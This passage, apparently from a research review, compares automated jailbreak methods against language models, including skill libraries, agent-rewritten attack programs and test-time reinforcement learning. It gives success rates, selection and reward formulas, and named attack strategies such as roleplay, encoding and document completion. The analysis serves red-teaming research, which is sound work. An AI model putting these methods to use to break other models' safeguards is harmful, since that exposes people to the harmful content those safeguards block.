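Recent studies report very different success rates for TAP on the HarmBench benchmark. In *JailbreakSkill*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that it succeeded on 64% of harmful requests against GPT-4.1 within ten queries. In *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran TAP with a small untrained attacker and a budget of 120 attacks per request, and it succeeded on only 14.5% of requests against GPT-4.1 mini. Independent attempts by the same attacker succeeded on 49%. The studies used different judges and slightly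 different targets, so neither result settles how TAP compares with a trained attacker.

### Growing a library of strategies

AutoDAN-Turbo and JailbreakSkill keep what they learn from one request for use on the next. AutoDAN-Turbo stores descriptions of strategies that have worked, while JailbreakSkill stores procedures, called skills, that a small language model follows to rewrite a request. JailbreakSkill starts with 16 skills taken from earlier jailbreaks, such as encoding, roleplay and table filling.

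A planner chooses the next skill by balancing past success against the need to try neglected ones. For each category of harm, it picks the skill with the highest value of

*z* + 0.45 √(log *N* / *n*),

where *z* is the skill's average score in that category, *n* is the number of times the planner has used it there, and *N* is the total number of attempts in the category. Suppose that after 100 attempts, one skill has averaged 0.6 over 50 uses and another has averaged 0.4 over 4 uses. Their values are 0.74 and 0.88, so the planner tries the less familiar skill.

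After one pass through all the requests, a stronger model looks for patterns in the failures. It then revises a skill, combines several, or writes a new one. A new skill goes into the library if it works on at least one request for which all earlier attempts failed.

Even the original 16 skills show what an attacker could miss by relying on one pattern. When each skill had one attempt per request, the best single skill for each target and benchmark solved 54.0% of requests, while the whole set solved 72.6%. Some of that difference comes from having 16 attempts instead of one. On HarmBench, about 11 of the 16 skills solved at least one request that every other skill missed.

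The same problem affects the evidence that a growing library helps. JailbreakSkill used up to 10 queries per request before it wrote new skills and up to 20 more afterwards. The table shows average success on the five models that Wen, Li and colleagues tested at both stages:

| Method | AdvBench, 10 queries | AdvBench, 30 queries | HarmBench, 10 queries | HarmBench, 30 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
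| TAP | 63% | 75% | 40% | 51% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 27% | 53% | 18% | 40% |
| JailbreakSkill | 57% | 74% | 54% | 68% |

The extra queries raised the success rate of TAP, which has no library, by 12 percentage points on AdvBench and 11 on HarmBench. JailbreakSkill gained only a little more, 17 and 13 points. The new skills made a clear difference on one target, GPT-5.4, where JailbreakSkill's success rate on AdvBench rose from 14% to 62% and TAP's from 20% to 28%.

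One of the learned strategies presents a request as an unfinished document to complete. Wen, Li and colleagues describe it as novel. The starting library already included code completion and table filling. By the grades of novelty used here, document completion is a new block if the grammar lists those two separately, but only a variant if it groups them under "complete this structure".

Training can also start from such a library. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o extract ideas from a large collection of jailbreak papers, then used them to prepare an attacker for training. After one round, the attacker succeeded 73% of the time against one specially defended model, and its attacks succeeded 57% of the time when transferred to another. They wanted the attacker to discover new strategies, but because it started with ideas from the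 literature, it is hard to tell whether it did so or just used those ideas skillfully.

### Rewriting the attack program

AutoRISE (Gautam and colleagues, April 2026) gives a coding agent more freedom than a library allows. The agent can change how the attack program chooses targets, combines techniques or builds a prompt in several stages, but it can't change the code that evaluates the results.

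Each cycle takes five minutes. The agent reads the latest attacks, responses and judges' explanations, forms a hypothesis about why some attacks failed, and edits the program to test it. Three judge models from different companies vote on each response. The agent keeps the edit if it raises the score

*S* = 0.6*s* + 0.1(*d* + *n* + *c* + *t*),

and otherwise undoes it. Here *s* is the success rate, *d* is the average embedding distance between prompts, and *n* is the share of prompts unlike those of the last three cycles. The last two terms measure breadth: *c* is the share of harm categories with at least three successes, and *t* is the share of targets with at least one. Like other embedding measures, *d* and *n* can rise without any new strategy.

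Gautam and colleagues ran AutoRISE once against four easier models and once against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. The two runs cost $116 in total and took about 15 hours. The run against the easier models produced 579 successful jailbreaks at about 7 cents each, and the run against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini produced 258 at about 29 cents each. The team then selected 200 prompts from each run and tried them on other models.

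On five models that neither run had attacked, the prompts from the easier run succeeded 40.0% of the time on average, those from the harder run 35.7%, and the best existing prompt set 23.0%. The harder run's prompts did better on the three models from outside OpenAI, succeeding 42% of the time compared with 36% for the easier run's. On GPT-5.2, even the harder run's prompts succeeded only 8.5% of the time.

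None of the fixed prompt sets that AutoRISE competed against was adapted to the targets, and none came from an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Its results therefore show that an untrained agent with feedback can beat existing collections of attacks with few resources, but not that rewriting a program finds more attacks than training an attacker does.

AutoPI was compared with a trained attacker, and it succeeded less often but used more of the known techniques. Its prompts came from a taxonomy of techniques, so such a list can evidently lead an untrained model to attacks that training does not encourage.

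### Training on one request at a time

Most trained attackers stop learning before they are tested. Hu and colleagues argue that this is a weakness on hard requests, because a fixed attacker rarely writes anything that works on them and extra attempts mostly repeat the same failures. Their method, Red-TTT (October 2026), trains the attacker during the attack. It splits 120 attempts on one request into rounds, updates a small set of added weights after each round, and discards those weights before the next request.

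An attack on a single request needs only one success, so Red-TTT concentrates on the best attempts. If the attempts in a round have rewards *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, the advantage of attempt *i* among *k* attempts is

*A*ᵢ = exp(κ*r*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(κ*r*ⱼ) − 1/*k*,

where κ grows from round to round. Suppose eight attempts earn rewards of 1, 0.8 and six zeros. GRPO would give the two best attempts advantages of 1.97 and 1.46, so it would reinforce both strongly. With κ = 10, Red-TTT gives them 0.76 and −0.01, so it reinforces only the best. The update also includes the best attempts from earlier rounds, in case the attacker no longer writes anything like them.

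Hu and colleagues tested Red-TTT with three attackers built on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. One had only plain instructions, one used ReNeLLM, a hand-designed method of rewriting requests and nesting them in scenarios, and one was Jailbreak-R1, which had already been through reinforcement learning. Averaged over four targets, including gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, their success rates on HarmBench were:

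| Attacker | One attempt | 120 attempts, fixed weights | 120 attempts, Red-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 5.5% | 38.1% | 57.3% |
| ReNeLLM | 10.0% | 68.3% | 80.9% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 10.1% | 61.4% | 79.0% |

The middle column is unusually useful because it compares reinforcement learning with hand-written methods on the same model and budget. Earlier training raised the success rate by 23 percentage points over plain instructions, but the hand-designed rewriting raised it by 30. Jailbreak-R1 beat ReNeLLM on only one of the four targets. But Jailbreak-R1 is just one trained attacker and is weaker than RL-Hammer on AdvBench, so a better attacker might have reversed the order.

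Red-TTT improved all three attackers on every target. It also solved between 23% and 69% of the requests on which the fixed attacker had failed 120 times. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of learning, because the fixed attacker would probably have solved some of those requests with another 120 attempts.

The gain depended on how the attacker was trained. With the plain-instruction attacker and Llama-3-8B as the target, Red-TTT succeeded on 66% of requests. Replacing its weighting with GRPO's lowered the success rate to 50%, almost the same as the 49% the attacker reached without training. Leaving out the earlier best attempts lowered the success rate to 46%. Hu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty but dropped it because, with it, the attacker never progressed from failure to success.

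Hu and colleagues also kept sampling from the fixed attacker in that setting. It needed about 17 times as many attempts, or roughly 2,000 per request, to match Red-TTT's success rate. In this case, training mainly saved attempts. They don't report whether the two attackers solved the same requests or used the same strategies, so Red-TTT may still have found attacks that the fixed attacker would almost never write.
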